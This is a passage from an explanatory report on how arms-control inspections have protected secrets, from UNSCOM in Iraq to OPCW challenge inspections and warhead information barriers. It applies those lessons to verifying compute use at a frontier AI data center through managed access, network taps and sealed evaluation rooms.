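Suppose an inspection agency has carried out 3,000 inspections with no known leaks. If every leak were discovered, this record would imply with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about one in 1,000 inspections. If only one leak in ten is discovered, the same record is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 100.

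The hidden antennas in Iraq show that spying can stay secret for years. The public learned of them about three years after the relays went into service, and only because officials talked to a reporter. If Gellman's account is right, Iraqi technicians handled the relay stations without finding the antennas. Some of UNSCOM's own technical staff detected strange bursts of radio transmission but couldn't identify the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters.

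A rate per inspection is also a poor measure of the danger to stored records, because one break-in can expose the results of many years of inspections. Few of the plants the OPCW visits hold anything as valuable to a rival state as the weights of a frontier model, so the owner of the example site should expect more determined spying than an ordinary chemical plant attracts.

### Who employed the inspectors and who kept the data

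| Case | Who did the work | Whose equipment | Who kept the data | What outsiders took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring in Iraq | UNSCOM inspectors, many on loan from governments | Commercial scanners, then US receivers | Britain, Israel and the US, then mainly the US | Iraqi security communications (confirmed) |
| Camera relays in Iraq | US technicians on loan to UNSCOM | US-built relay stations | The US | Iraqi military communications (unnamed officials) |
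| IAEA in Iran | IAEA staff | The IAEA's | The IAEA, which reports to member states | Confidential reports (confirmed), scientists' names (unproven) |
| OPCW in 2018 | OPCW staff | The OPCW's | The OPCW and outside laboratories | Nothing known |
| Chemical plant database in 2024 | The plants' own staff | A US government database | The US government | Nothing known |

In both Iraqi operations, a government with aims beyond the inspection supplied people and equipment and received the data first. Control of the data may have mattered most. UNSCOM had approved the radio scanners, and distrust between UNSCOM and Washington was worst after the NSA began deciding what UNSCOM could see. But there are too few cases to separate the causes. The United States also wanted Saddam Hussein out of power, and a government with less to gain might have behaved better with the same access.

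Inspectors don't have to be neutral for an agreement to work. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) counted 99 verification arrangements in 31 agreements for *Who Watches?*, a short research project at Uppsala University. In 58 of the 61 arrangements between two states, the states checked each other directly. Such inspectors openly work for the other side, so the inspected party knows whom to watch. This didn't prevent quarrels under Open Skies, but it avoids the deception used in Iraq, where technicians supposedly working for the UN were secretly working for Washington.

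At the example site, a network tap that a rival's engineers build, service and read would be uncomfortably similar to the Iraqi camera relays. An international inspectorate could avoid this by owning its devices, employing the people who maintain them and analysing the data itself. But it would need engineers who understand frontier AI clusters, and most of them work for the companies and countries it would inspect. If it had to borrow them, as UNSCOM borrowed its camera technicians, their employers could use them to spy.

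## How do arms-control treaties protect secrets during inspections?

Many arms-control treaties limit what inspectors see because they can't stop inspectors from passing it on. Some of the most detailed rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993 and the OPCW has overseen since 1997.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another member of breaking the treaty can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of a site in that country. The other country can't refuse, even if it never declared the site. Private companies have to accept these inspections too. According to BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that hosts the inspectors, an American company can face one even if the rules don't require it to declare anything. Inspectors looking for nerve gas at a missile base or a drug factory could therefore see secrets that have nothing to do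 with chemical weapons.

### What the inspected party may hide

The treaty rules, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, let the inspected state protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. They list these measures as examples:

| Measure | What it protects | What the inspectors lose |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Plans, formulas, names of customers | Documents that might explain what the site does |
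| Covering displays, stores and equipment | Design details | Sight of everything except the covered object's size and rough shape |
| Logging off computers and turning off data displays | Information on screens | Live production figures |
| Testing samples only for chemicals on the treaty's lists, or what they break down into | Recipes for other products | Any chance of finding an unlisted poison |
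| Letting inspectors choose a share of the buildings or rooms at random | The overall picture of the site | Certainty about the places they didn't choose |
| Admitting only individual inspectors to some areas, in exceptional cases | Secrets that few people should see | The expertise of the rest of the team |

The limit on sample analysis helps protect secrets, but it can also cause inspectors to miss violations. Until June 2020, the treaty's lists did not include the family of nerve agents used against Sergei Skripal, so a test restricted to listed chemicals could have missed them.

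In return, a state that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the suspicion in some other way. It must also show that whatever it covered or closed off is not being used for the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may restrict access to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation.

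A state that makes a reasonable effort and still fails to convince the inspectors has not broken this rule. But the inspectors' report must describe how much access and cooperation they received, so other governments can see whether the state hid too much.

Inspectors should also start with the least intrusive methods, avoid recording anything clearly unrelated to the suspicion, and discard irrelevant material collected by mistake. No citizen of the accusing or inspected state may join the team. The accusing state can name an observer, who may contact the accusing state's embassy throughout the visit, but the inspected state decides how much of the site the observer sees.

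The confidentiality rules in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* also protect information after inspectors collect it. Inspectors can leave photographs and plans locked up at the inspected site instead of taking them to headquarters. The OPCW stores records, as far as possible, in a form that doesn't identify the facility. A state gets 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee is cleared to see that state's confidential information, and employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

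Such rules would have prevented some of what went wrong in Iraq, where an outside government controlled much of the data. But the OPCW accepts no liability if an employee breaks them. Its head can discipline the employee and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. These steps would do little to help a company that had lost a valuable process to a competitor.

### A challenge inspection from notice to report

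Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries worked through an invented case. The United States suspects that a state-owned chemical complex of about 700 acres is making chemical weapons. Its evidence includes a doctor's account of a conversation with a plant worker, an intercepted telephone call about shortages of raw materials, and infrared images of unusual activity at night. American diplomats hand the request to the head of the OPCW at 7:45 on a Monday morning. Under the treaty's rules, the inspection would go like this:

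1. The OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes a three-quarters majority, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part.
2. The accused state learns which site the inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they arrive in the country.
3. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it has to start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
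4. Within 24 hours of their arrival, it accepts the boundary that the accuser drew around the site or proposes another that encloses it. It has to bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours.
5. The two sides can argue about the boundary for another 72 hours. If they can't agree, the inspected state's version applies. Meanwhile the inspectors watch the exits and can take air and soil samples just outside.
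6. No later than 108 hours after their arrival in the country, the inspectors get managed access to the site. They have 84 hours for the inspection unless the inspected state agrees to more.
7. They submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the OPCW to withhold unrelated secrets. The final report is due within 30 days.

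In one hypothetical case, the OPCW wants to send 30 inspectors, but only two airlines fly to the destination, and each has ten free seats a day.

With the minimum notice, the owner of an undeclared site could have five days between learning of the inspection and letting inspectors in. Declared sites have to open sooner. Five days may not be enough to remove every trace of a chemical weapons plant, and inspectors can examine vehicles that might be carrying equipment away, but they can't search departing staff or their private cars. The timetable works much better for evidence that is bulky or leaves residues than for a computer job that the owner can stop with one command.

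No state had requested a challenge inspection when Tucker's workshop met, and apparently none has since. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. Tucker's explanations include political considerations, the need to protect the intelligence behind an accusation, and fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, the OPCW has successfully handled a range of compliance problems with measures such as informal clarification and technical assistance.

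The challenge inspection rules are almost 30 years old, but no suspicious government has used them at a site that a hostile government wanted to protect, so the evidence about how well they keep secrets comes from exercises.

### What the British trials found

While the Chemical Weapons Convention was still being negotiated, several governments worried about letting inspectors into secret military sites. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that some American officials had begun to favour a limited right to refuse inspections. British defence minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament that Britain had held six practice challenge inspections at its own government sites over two years (Hansard, 1990). They were meant to test whether Britain could show that it was complying without revealing legitimate military secrets.

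Cooper, a technical adviser to the British negotiators, describes two trial inspections in detail in *Inspections on Request* (1990). One took place at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons. The hosts let the inspectors choose 20% of the visible storage bunkers, then asked them to wait while staff covered sensitive features inside. The staff were checked on their way in and out to make sure they weren't removing anything. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons, and the inspectors entered them without learning the capacity and contents of the whole store.

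The other trial was at a site where Britain designed and made parts for nuclear weapons. The hosts divided its most sensitive building into about 40 zones, which didn't always match the rooms, and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them to inspect. The hosts covered equipment in every chosen zone and divided some zones further, so that the inspectors saw only part of each. According to Cooper, the inspectors couldn't work out the purpose of the building or what materials it handled, even though one of them was a nuclear scientist.

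Britain developed this method of random selection because its earlier trials had gone badly. Hosts had negotiated over every door, and inspectors who got into a building sometimes found it empty. The inspectors became more suspicious and demanded more access, which put more secrets at risk. Cooper advised hosts to decide in advance the minimum that must stay hidden at each site, and to be generous with access to the rest.

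Cooper also thought that a free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them. That seems too strong. An inspector who chooses eight zones out of 40 has the following chances of finding a violation, assuming that a visit to a zone always reveals what is in it:

| Zones containing something forbidden | Chance of choosing at least one of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 50% |
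| 10 | 92% |

A 20% chance of discovery might deter a government that would suffer badly if caught, but a reckless one may accept those odds, since it has an 80% chance of avoiding discovery. Randomly choosing where to inspect works much better when the forbidden activity needs a lot of space.

The hosts could not hide some facts. Cooper accepted that Britain couldn't plausibly deny that a secret site existed once another country had asked to inspect it. A foreign team would also have learned roughly how big the site was and where the hosts put the covers. He doesn't say how many smaller secrets the inspectors learned. Britain submitted a 25-page analysis, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), to the negotiators.

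Britain also ran these trials at its own sites, with no rival intelligence service to piece together what the inspectors saw. The officials who reported success wanted the treaty to work. In the two trials that Cooper describes, the hosts were hiding nuclear secrets from inspectors looking for chemical weapons. The trials are fairly good evidence that managed access can protect secrets during a short visit, but weaker evidence that it would expose a determined cheat.

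France and Canada also ran trials, according to the bulletin that published Cooper's article. The French trial took place at an army ammunition depot that France called not particularly sensitive, and the Canadian one at a Merck Frosst drug factory in Quebec. By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held practice challenge inspections. Tucker notes that these exercises used teams of about ten inspectors, but a large site might need many more.

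John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that the owner of even the most sensitive building can offer some form of access. But he warned hosts against being too helpful, because inspectors in the trials began to suspect that such hosts were leading them away from something. He also advised hosts who didn't know an answer to find it before replying, since a wrong answer can look like a lie.

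### Watching the gate of a missile factory

Some treaties keep inspectors out of the most secret buildings. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of ground-launched missiles. Each side worried that the other would keep making them, but Greco explains that the United States refused to open its missile factories to inspectors because it wanted to protect its military secrets.

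The two sides agreed to monitor the factory gates instead. From 1988 to 2001, up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived near the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors lived near a rocket-motor factory in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and continued to assemble the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar-looking first stage. Inspectors could weigh and measure vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile and have a few missile canisters opened each year.

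The Americans also installed an X-ray machine at Votkinsk to distinguish the two missiles. In early 1990 the factory shipped several missiles without letting the inspectors X-ray them, and the two governments had to settle how the machine would operate. So even a check at the gate could cause a dispute over how much an instrument revealed. But the monitoring lasted the full 13 years the treaty allowed, and inspectors never needed to see how either factory made its missiles.

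In ordinary inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the inspected side operated the measuring devices at the inspectors' request. It could also examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival and impound anything unsuitable. These rules protected the inspected side's secrets but gave inspectors more reason to suspect the readings, as borrowing a laptop from that side would.

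The 1990 treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons, relied even more on size. According to Greco, the inspected state could keep inspectors out of places it designated "sensitive points", but it had to say whether those places held any weapons limited by the treaty. It could also refuse to open any container less than two metres wide, high or long. This hardly hindered inspectors looking for tanks, because a tank would not fit in such a container.

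The gate method depends on something large having to pass through the gate, which model weights don't.

### Nuclear sites and the national security exclusion

After the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA discovered how much of Iraq's nuclear weapons program its routine inspections had missed. It responded in 1997 with the model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, so they can look for undeclared nuclear work.

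A state can also ask for managed access under the Protocol to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety and security requirements, or to keep inspectors from learning things that would help someone build a nuclear weapon. But managed access must not prevent the IAEA from getting credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. If the state can't provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

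The United States accepted the Protocol with an extra exception, the national security exclusion, which lets it keep the IAEA away from any activity of direct national security significance and from related places and information. The United States decides for itself what qualifies. Britain's safeguards agreement with the IAEA has a similar exception, which allows exclusions "for national security reasons only".

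These exclusions do limited harm because both countries openly have nuclear weapons, so the inspections aren't meant to prove that they have none. Similar exclusions would do far more harm in an agreement to limit AI training, where a secret military data center might be what the other side is worried about.

Too much secrecy can also weaken an agreement. In 1991, Greco warned against confidentiality rules so strict that they prevent the openness other states need to trust a treaty. He wrote that there had been few cases of alleged misconduct by IAEA staff, and that they were not very significant. The bigger concern by then was whether the Agency could tell governments about the spread of nuclear weapons early enough for them to act.

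### Showing only yes or no

Covers and random choices don't protect a secret inside the object that inspectors need to check. A country that promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead has to show that the object is a real warhead, but even measuring its radiation could reveal part of the design. According to the UK government (2010), unrestricted access would expose national security secrets and breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

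An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and shows only an agreed result. A check with one would work like this:

1. Both sides agree what the device will measure and which result counts as a pass.
2. The owner puts the object in place, perhaps inside a closed container, and the device measures it.
3. The device compares the measurement with the agreed standard, without displaying the data.
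4. It shows "pass" or "fail" and keeps the rest secret.

The agreed standard can be a general property, such as the presence of plutonium, or a match with a reference object that inspectors already trust, known as the golden copy. The golden copy could be a warhead that inspectors picked at random from weapons in service, since a country is unlikely to put fake warheads on its missiles.

But both sides have to trust the device. The owner fears that it secretly stores or transmits the warhead's design, especially if the inspectors built it. The inspectors fear that it will show "pass" for anything, especially if the owner built it. Either side would struggle to check the device beforehand, because a modern chip has millions of parts, many too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

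Britain and Norway tried to solve this by jointly building a simple barrier, starting in 2007. They also practised managed access at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway in 2008 and 2009. The two countries swapped roles, so Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed state, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead (UK government, 2012). Britain had also studied its own warheads, taking measurements at each stage from their arrival at the facility until staff had taken them apart (UK government, 2005). These projects clarified the practical problems, but Britain and Norway are allies and had much less reason to suspect each other than two rivals would.

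Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, made a warhead-verification device simple enough to check. Its measuring circuit uses electronics but no computer chips or software. The circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, each around a centimetre across, which either side can X-ray or take apart. The raw signal, which might contain secrets, passes through only 15 of them.

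The method sends a beam of neutrons through the object. Different types of uranium absorb neutrons of different energies, and slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector. The circuit counts the neutrons that arrive within a chosen window of a few millionths of a second to measure how many uranium-235 (the type used in weapons) has absorbed. It also counts neutrons in a second window, where uranium absorbs few, so that the owner can't fake the result with a material that blocks neutrons of all energies. A row of lights shows the counts, and the circuit discards the rest of the signal before anything can record it.

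Kowitt and colleagues tested the device on thin pieces of uranium. The ratio between the two counts was 0.37 for highly enriched uranium and 0.48 for a fake made of depleted uranium. The difference was six times the measurement uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Even two counts could reveal something about a warhead, so the owner also puts a uranium foil of secret thickness into the beam. The foil stays in place while the inspectors measure the golden copy and then the warhead. If the two objects match, the ratios should match too, but the inspectors can't tell how much of the absorption comes from the foil. This protection is physical and doesn't depend on the circuit, but the inspectors have to make sure that nobody changes the foil between measurements.

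Inspectors can't easily use the circuit to answer a different question, because someone would have to physically adjust it. Kowitt and colleagues consider this a loss of flexibility, but it could reassure an owner who fears that inspectors will ask one question after another.

The device is far from ready for treaty use. The neutron source was unstable, and the main result uses only data from the two days when it ran steadily. Nobody has tested this version on a complete warhead or on a fake with a misleading shape. Kowitt and colleagues have no full procedure yet for checking the detector, cables and neutron source, any of which could also hide something.

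For the trust problem, they suggest that the inspecting party supply several copies of the equipment. The owner takes all but two apart, and the inspection uses the remaining two interchangeably. With *n* copies, they put the chance of an undetected switch at:

2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

For ten copies, the formula gives about a 2% chance that the last two are one particular pair, so it applies to a cheat who has to rig both. If only one of the ten is rigged, the chance that it is among the last two is 20%, which matters to an owner who could lose a secret to a single rigged device.

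Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has ever tried to confirm the dismantling of another's nuclear weapons under an arms-control agreement. Information barriers have worked in laboratories and joint exercises, but hostile governments have never had to rely on them for this.

### Factories with more than one use

Inspectors can ask a narrow question about a tank because they can recognize one by sight. A chemical factory is harder to inspect because the same equipment may be able to make pesticide one week and an ingredient for nerve gas the next. To find out what the factory has been doing, inspectors may need to know what it bought, what it mixed and where the product went, which is information a competitor would also want.

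Greco compares chemical weapons inspections with the IAEA's work at the time. The Agency tracked three materials (uranium, plutonium and thorium), whose radioactivity makes them easier to detect, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention covers a very large number of chemicals and needs many kinds of equipment to find them. A yes-or-no test for listed chemicals helps if the factory has left traces. Otherwise, inspectors have to look for inconsistencies, such as raw materials that don't match the declared product. Walker advised them to follow paper trails, and Tucker thinks they are more likely to find a suspicious pattern than filled weapons. The factory can remove sensitive papers, but those papers may be the best evidence that it has done nothing wrong.

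The problem is worse for biological weapons, because a vaccine factory can use much of the same equipment as a weapons program, and a cheater can destroy a culture and later grow a new one from a tiny sample. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned these weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations, with managed access to protect secrets.

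The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheats and would put both biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk. Members have not agreed on a verification protocol since. Both objections could apply to the same visit. Inspectors who see only steel tanks can't tell what the tanks are for, but if they also see the strains and production records, they may learn a company's most valuable secrets.

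Chemical companies had also worried about their secrets, and Greco describes regular meetings between their associations and the treaty's negotiators. The associations supported the ban in principle but pressed for better protection of business information. These discussions probably made the rules easier for companies to accept. But many of the substances chemical inspectors look for also leave detectable traces, an advantage that good relations with industry can't provide.

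## How could managed access work in an AI data center?

Inspectors could count the chips at the example site in two days while seeing little else. Finding out what the chips were used for during the year is much harder, because the evidence is data that the owner can't safely show inspectors. Researchers have therefore designed equipment that would check the data inside the building and send the inspecting party only the result.

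### A two-day visit

Suppose a site has 125 rows of ten racks, with 80 accelerators in each rack, and the two sides have agreed that the visit will only check whether the site holds exactly the 100,000 accelerators its owner declared. If it does, the chips can't have run for more than 876 million hours combined in a year. The inspectors won't learn how many of those hours went into training.

Managed access could limit what inspectors may test for, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by letting a state insist that samples be tested only for listed chemicals. But finding a listed chemical can be evidence of a violation, while finding AI chips is not, because a forbidden training run uses the same chips that serve customers. Someone looking at the chips afterwards can't tell which they were used for.

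The rival names four inspectors a month ahead, and the owner may object to any of them. The Convention keeps citizens of the accusing and inspected states off the team, but two rivals who want to check each other directly can't use that rule. The owner could instead refuse anyone who has recently worked for an AI developer. This would protect the owner's training methods, but it would also exclude the people most likely to notice an odd server. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study from the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests drawing inspectors from several organisations so that they watch one another. A mixed team is harder for one intelligence service to direct, but any member can still remember something and report it later.

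Inspectors could leave their phones, watches and laptops at the gate and use paper and pencils supplied by the data center's owner. The INF Treaty similarly let the inspected side examine inspectors' equipment and impound anything unsuitable. This protected missiles well because few people could memorize a detailed missile design. But an inspector could memorize an AI training method that is only a couple of lines of code.

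Escorts lead the inspectors along a fixed route through the loading dock and the halls, avoiding the offices and the control room. Staff have already turned off the screens, hidden labels that name customers and put panels over the network cabinets. British hosts took similar steps in their trial inspections, using covers to hide the design of nuclear equipment. A server's appearance is rarely secret, because the manufacturer probably sells the same model to other companies. The weights are secret, but a visitor couldn't see them even without a cover. The panels do keep the wiring secret, but they could also hide extra accelerators, so the inspectors choose a few cabinets for staff to open briefly.

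After lunch, the inspectors draw 25 of the 125 rows by lot, the same 20% share that the British hosts offered. If a pair of inspectors needs five minutes to count a rack, the 250 racks in those rows take about 21 hours. Two pairs can finish by working about five hours on each of the two days. Counting the whole site would take them more than six working days.

Suppose the owner packs twice the declared number of accelerators into five rows, hiding 4,000 extra accelerators that could together do 35 million hours of work a year. The inspectors have a 68% chance of choosing at least one of those rows. If the owner doubles the number in only one row, the chance falls to 20%.

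Drawing lots to choose what to inspect helps inspectors count chips, but it doesn't help them detect a computing job. The British hosts couldn't empty a bunker while the inspectors waited outside, and the owner of the example site couldn't quickly remove 4,000 accelerators. The owner could, however, stop a job or move it to another row without the inspectors or their escort noticing.

The inspectors also can't see the chips inside the servers. MIRI describes several ways to look closer. Inspectors can open a server, which takes it out of service for a while. They can X-ray it and compare the image with a known good example, or take it apart completely, destroying it if necessary. At MIRI's estimate of $4 million a rack, tearing down ten racks could cost $40 million. If 1% of the racks contained something forbidden, there would still be only about a 10% chance of picking at least one of them.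 On this visit, the inspectors settle for opening one server in each of the 25 rows.

The inspectors spend part of the second day recording serial numbers with a handheld reader. Under the INF Treaty, the inspected side operated the measuring devices, which gave inspectors a reason to doubt the readings. Here the rival brings ten identical readers. The owner takes eight apart and lets the inspectors use the other two, as Kowitt and colleagues suggested for warhead detectors. The readers stay at the site afterwards, so nobody can leave with data stored in them. But the owner could have put false labels on its servers, and even a working reader would record the false serial numbers.

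Cameras have recorded every vehicle leaving the site since the owner received notice of the visit. This is a stricter version of a rule for challenge inspections, and it works about as well for racks of chips as for missiles. The 4,000 hidden accelerators would fill 50 ordinary racks, so the owner would need trucks to remove them. The cameras can't detect data leaving through a cable. Guards also search the inspectors on their way out, which can turn up a memory card but not a diagram that someone has memorised.

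Before the inspectors leave, both sides read and sign the same short report. It gives the number of accelerators in each chosen row, the servers that staff opened, and every request that the owner refused. The owner can ask for unrelated secrets to be left out, as states can with OPCW reports, but can't change the count. These rules limit what the inspectors write down, but the inspectors can still tell their own intelligence service what they saw.

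### Building AI data centers apart from other sites

Managed access is easier when a building holds few secrets unrelated to the inspection, which supports Harack and colleagues' advice to build AI data centers away from military and other sensitive sites. An owner that followed this advice would have fewer legitimate reasons to keep inspectors out of a room, and inspectors would have more reason to be suspicious if it did so.

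Daley uses a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that supports the idea. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and look different from civilian buildings, so an outsider can count them without learning much else. Nobody can tell from outside whether a fermentation tank is making a vaccine or a weapon. An AI data center is as easy to find as a silo, but its activity is as hard to judge as the tank's. Separate siting would help with the surroundings but wouldn't show what the chips were doing.

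It also wouldn't separate customers who share the same machines. An army that rents computing time at the example site is a military user even if the nearest barracks is 100 kilometres away. The owner would have to move that work to a data center reserved for the military, and the rival would then want to know whether forbidden training was happening there. An agreement could limit the number of chips at such exempt sites, but somebody would have to check that limit too.

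The proposal suits data centers that companies have not built yet. Moving the 100,000 accelerators at the example site would be expensive, and the owner would probably lose months of computing. If a site were known to do only frontier training, attackers would also know which building matters most. Still, new sites could at least avoid being built on an arms supplier's grounds, as the Yandex data center at Sasovo was.

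### Checking the data without taking it out

Human visits lack what Daley calls filterability, a way to collect evidence of compliance separately from everything else. Software might provide it. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that programmers can write code that keeps and sends only the agreed result, and that both sides can read all of the code beforehand.

Harack says that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated how several organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on private data from each of them, without revealing the data to one another. This method depends on hardware features such as confidential computing, which protects data inside a chip while the chip works on it, so the data's owners have to trust the chip as well as the program. Harack thinks these protections are probably good enough for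 commercial models, but wouldn't rely on them to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that MIRI published in June 2026, tries to remove that need for trust. The system would work like this:

1. Engineers divide the machines into groups that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. In each cable, a glass splitter sends a copy of the light to a network tap.
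2. The tap turns each block of traffic into a cryptographic commitment. It sends only these short codes to the inspecting party, which can't work out the traffic from them.
3. The owner receives a copy of everything that the tap sends. It computes the same codes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else.
4. The owner keeps the original traffic and a list of what each block contains, such as an answer to a customer or a downloaded file.
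5. Later, the inspecting party chooses some of the codes at random. It sends its choice through a one-way link into an isolated evaluation room inside the data center.
6. The owner supplies the original data for those codes. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check that the data match the codes. They rerun the work and test whether the agreement allowed it.
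7. The computers compare their results. If they agree, a short answer in the agreed form leaves the room, and both sides receive it.

The codes prevent the owner from rewriting its history. If the owner deletes a block or supplies different data, the records won't match the codes, which counts as a failure by the owner. If the data match but the rerun gives a different result, the owner may have lied about the work, or there may be a technical fault. If the computers give different answers from one another, no answer leaves the room and an investigation begins.

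The evaluation room works like the information barrier in a warhead inspection, which measures a warhead's secret radiation but shows the inspecting party only the agreed answer. In the evaluation room, the secret input is recorded traffic, along with the weights and code needed to rerun the work. The inspecting party doesn't receive even an encrypted copy of this data, so it can't store one and try to break the encryption years later.

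### What the room could tell a rival about the example site

The owner could put its job log into the room, divided into entries of one accelerator-hour each. The computers would add up the training hours, check some entries against the recorded traffic, and report to the rival whether the total stayed within 300 million hours.

Cankaya uses a standard formula for the number of checks. If a share *p* of the entries is false and the room checks *n* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false entry is:

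1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, the room has a 95% chance of catching an owner that falsified 0.1% of its log. At the example site, 0.1% is 876,000 accelerator-hours, enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than 0.5% of the 90-day run in the earlier example. A site ten times as large would need no more checks to rule out the same percentage, but that percentage would represent ten times as many hours.

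The calculation assumes that checking a false entry always exposes it and that all entries represent the same amount of work. If an entry covered a whole job, the owner could hide a huge run with one false entry, and 3,000 checks might easily miss it. The log therefore has to be very detailed, and the owner can accept the risk of recording that much detail only because the log never leaves the building.

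Cankaya wants to check much more than total hours. The paper's examples of possible rules include running only approved models and banning uses such as AI-enabled fraud, so the taps would record enough to identify every piece of work. The software in the room could also be changed to match new rules. An owner may see this flexibility as a danger, since a room that can run any program could be used to find out anything the recorded data reveals. The warhead circuit that Kowitt and colleagues built is safer in this respect because it has no software to change.

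The inspecting party may want to keep some of its tests secret. Harack's example is a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which might itself contain dangerous information. An owner that knew the questions could also train its model to pass. But if the owner can't read a test, it is harder for the owner to be sure that the test doesn't extract a secret. This is a reason for the example site to stick to hours, which need no secret test.

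### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Cankaya advises the field to stop prioritizing the development of a chip that both sides trust, although one would make the system much simpler. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip without adding parts or changing its layout, so even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. Nuclear specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, but according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

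In Cankaya's design, the two sides have to agree only on the parts that contain no computer logic. The main one is the splitter, which in its simplest form is glass fibres fused together. Either side can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory at short notice. The splitters send both sides the same signals, which each side checks on its own computer.

A sabotaged tap might send the correct codes and still hide a message in their timing or in small changes to the light. To prevent this, the owner converts the signal to electricity and sends it out again as fresh light, at times the tap doesn't control. The owner could change the codes during this step, so another splitter returns a copy to the inspecting party's own device, which compares it with what the tap sent. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*,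 describe this equipment in more detail, including a procedure like a coin toss for producing random numbers that neither side controls.

The evaluation room needs powerful chips to rerun AI work, but these chips are too complicated for anyone to check fully. Each side would therefore use a small, simple device to supervise them. The device would send the inputs to the powerful chips and compare their output with the result the owner claimed. It would not send them the claimed result, so a sabotaged chip couldn't use it to fake a match.

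This makes it hard to falsify a result, but it gives the owner less reassurance, because one set of computers in the room belongs to the rival's side and works on the owner's weights and customer data. Only the room's isolation and the checks on what leaves it protect the owner. Cankaya accepts that even a few leaked bits could matter there. For example, a device could be designed to cause an error, and the missing answer would send one bit. The two sides would have to agree on how many such errors to tolerate before investigating.

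Cankaya's alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The rival's computers would never have access to the weights. One existing system took about 13 minutes on a single Nvidia A100 chip to produce a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, Cankaya estimates, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a fleet of 200,000 chips. If every proof passed, the inspecting party could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's answers broke the rules.

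However, standard proof systems of this kind hide the model's weights but require its architecture to be public, which a company as guarded as Anthropic would be very unlikely to accept. Researchers have hidden the architecture for one older family of models. The proofs also don't yet reproduce the exact rounding errors of AI chips, which is necessary for a precise comparison.

### Why the building still needs guards

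A network tap is useless if the owner can run another cable around it. Someone could also replace a tap or alter a splitter. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters, the equipment they handle, the taps' cables and the outside perimeter. Seals that show tampering would help, but Cankaya doesn't expect seals alone to stop a leading state any time soon.

So visitors would still be needed alongside the machines. The two-day inspection brought in four people, whereas cameras, sensors and perhaps guards from several countries would stay all year. The guards wouldn't have to read any data, but they would learn the building's layout and routines, which could be useful to a saboteur. An owner following the level 5 draft would also have to escort them everywhere inside the protected area.

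Arms-control researchers at Uppsala University (2026) propose continuous monitoring as the main check on AI infrastructure, with inspectors visiting the site to examine anomalies. Anomalies could be common even if nobody cheated. If one honest check in 100,000 failed for a technical reason and the room made 10,000 checks a day, there would be a false alarm about every ten days. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the inspecting party treated every fault as cheating, but that the other side could pass off cheating as faults if the inspecting party never suspected it. The two sides would need long joint tests to learn what ordinary faults look like.

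### A cheat who wants to stay hidden

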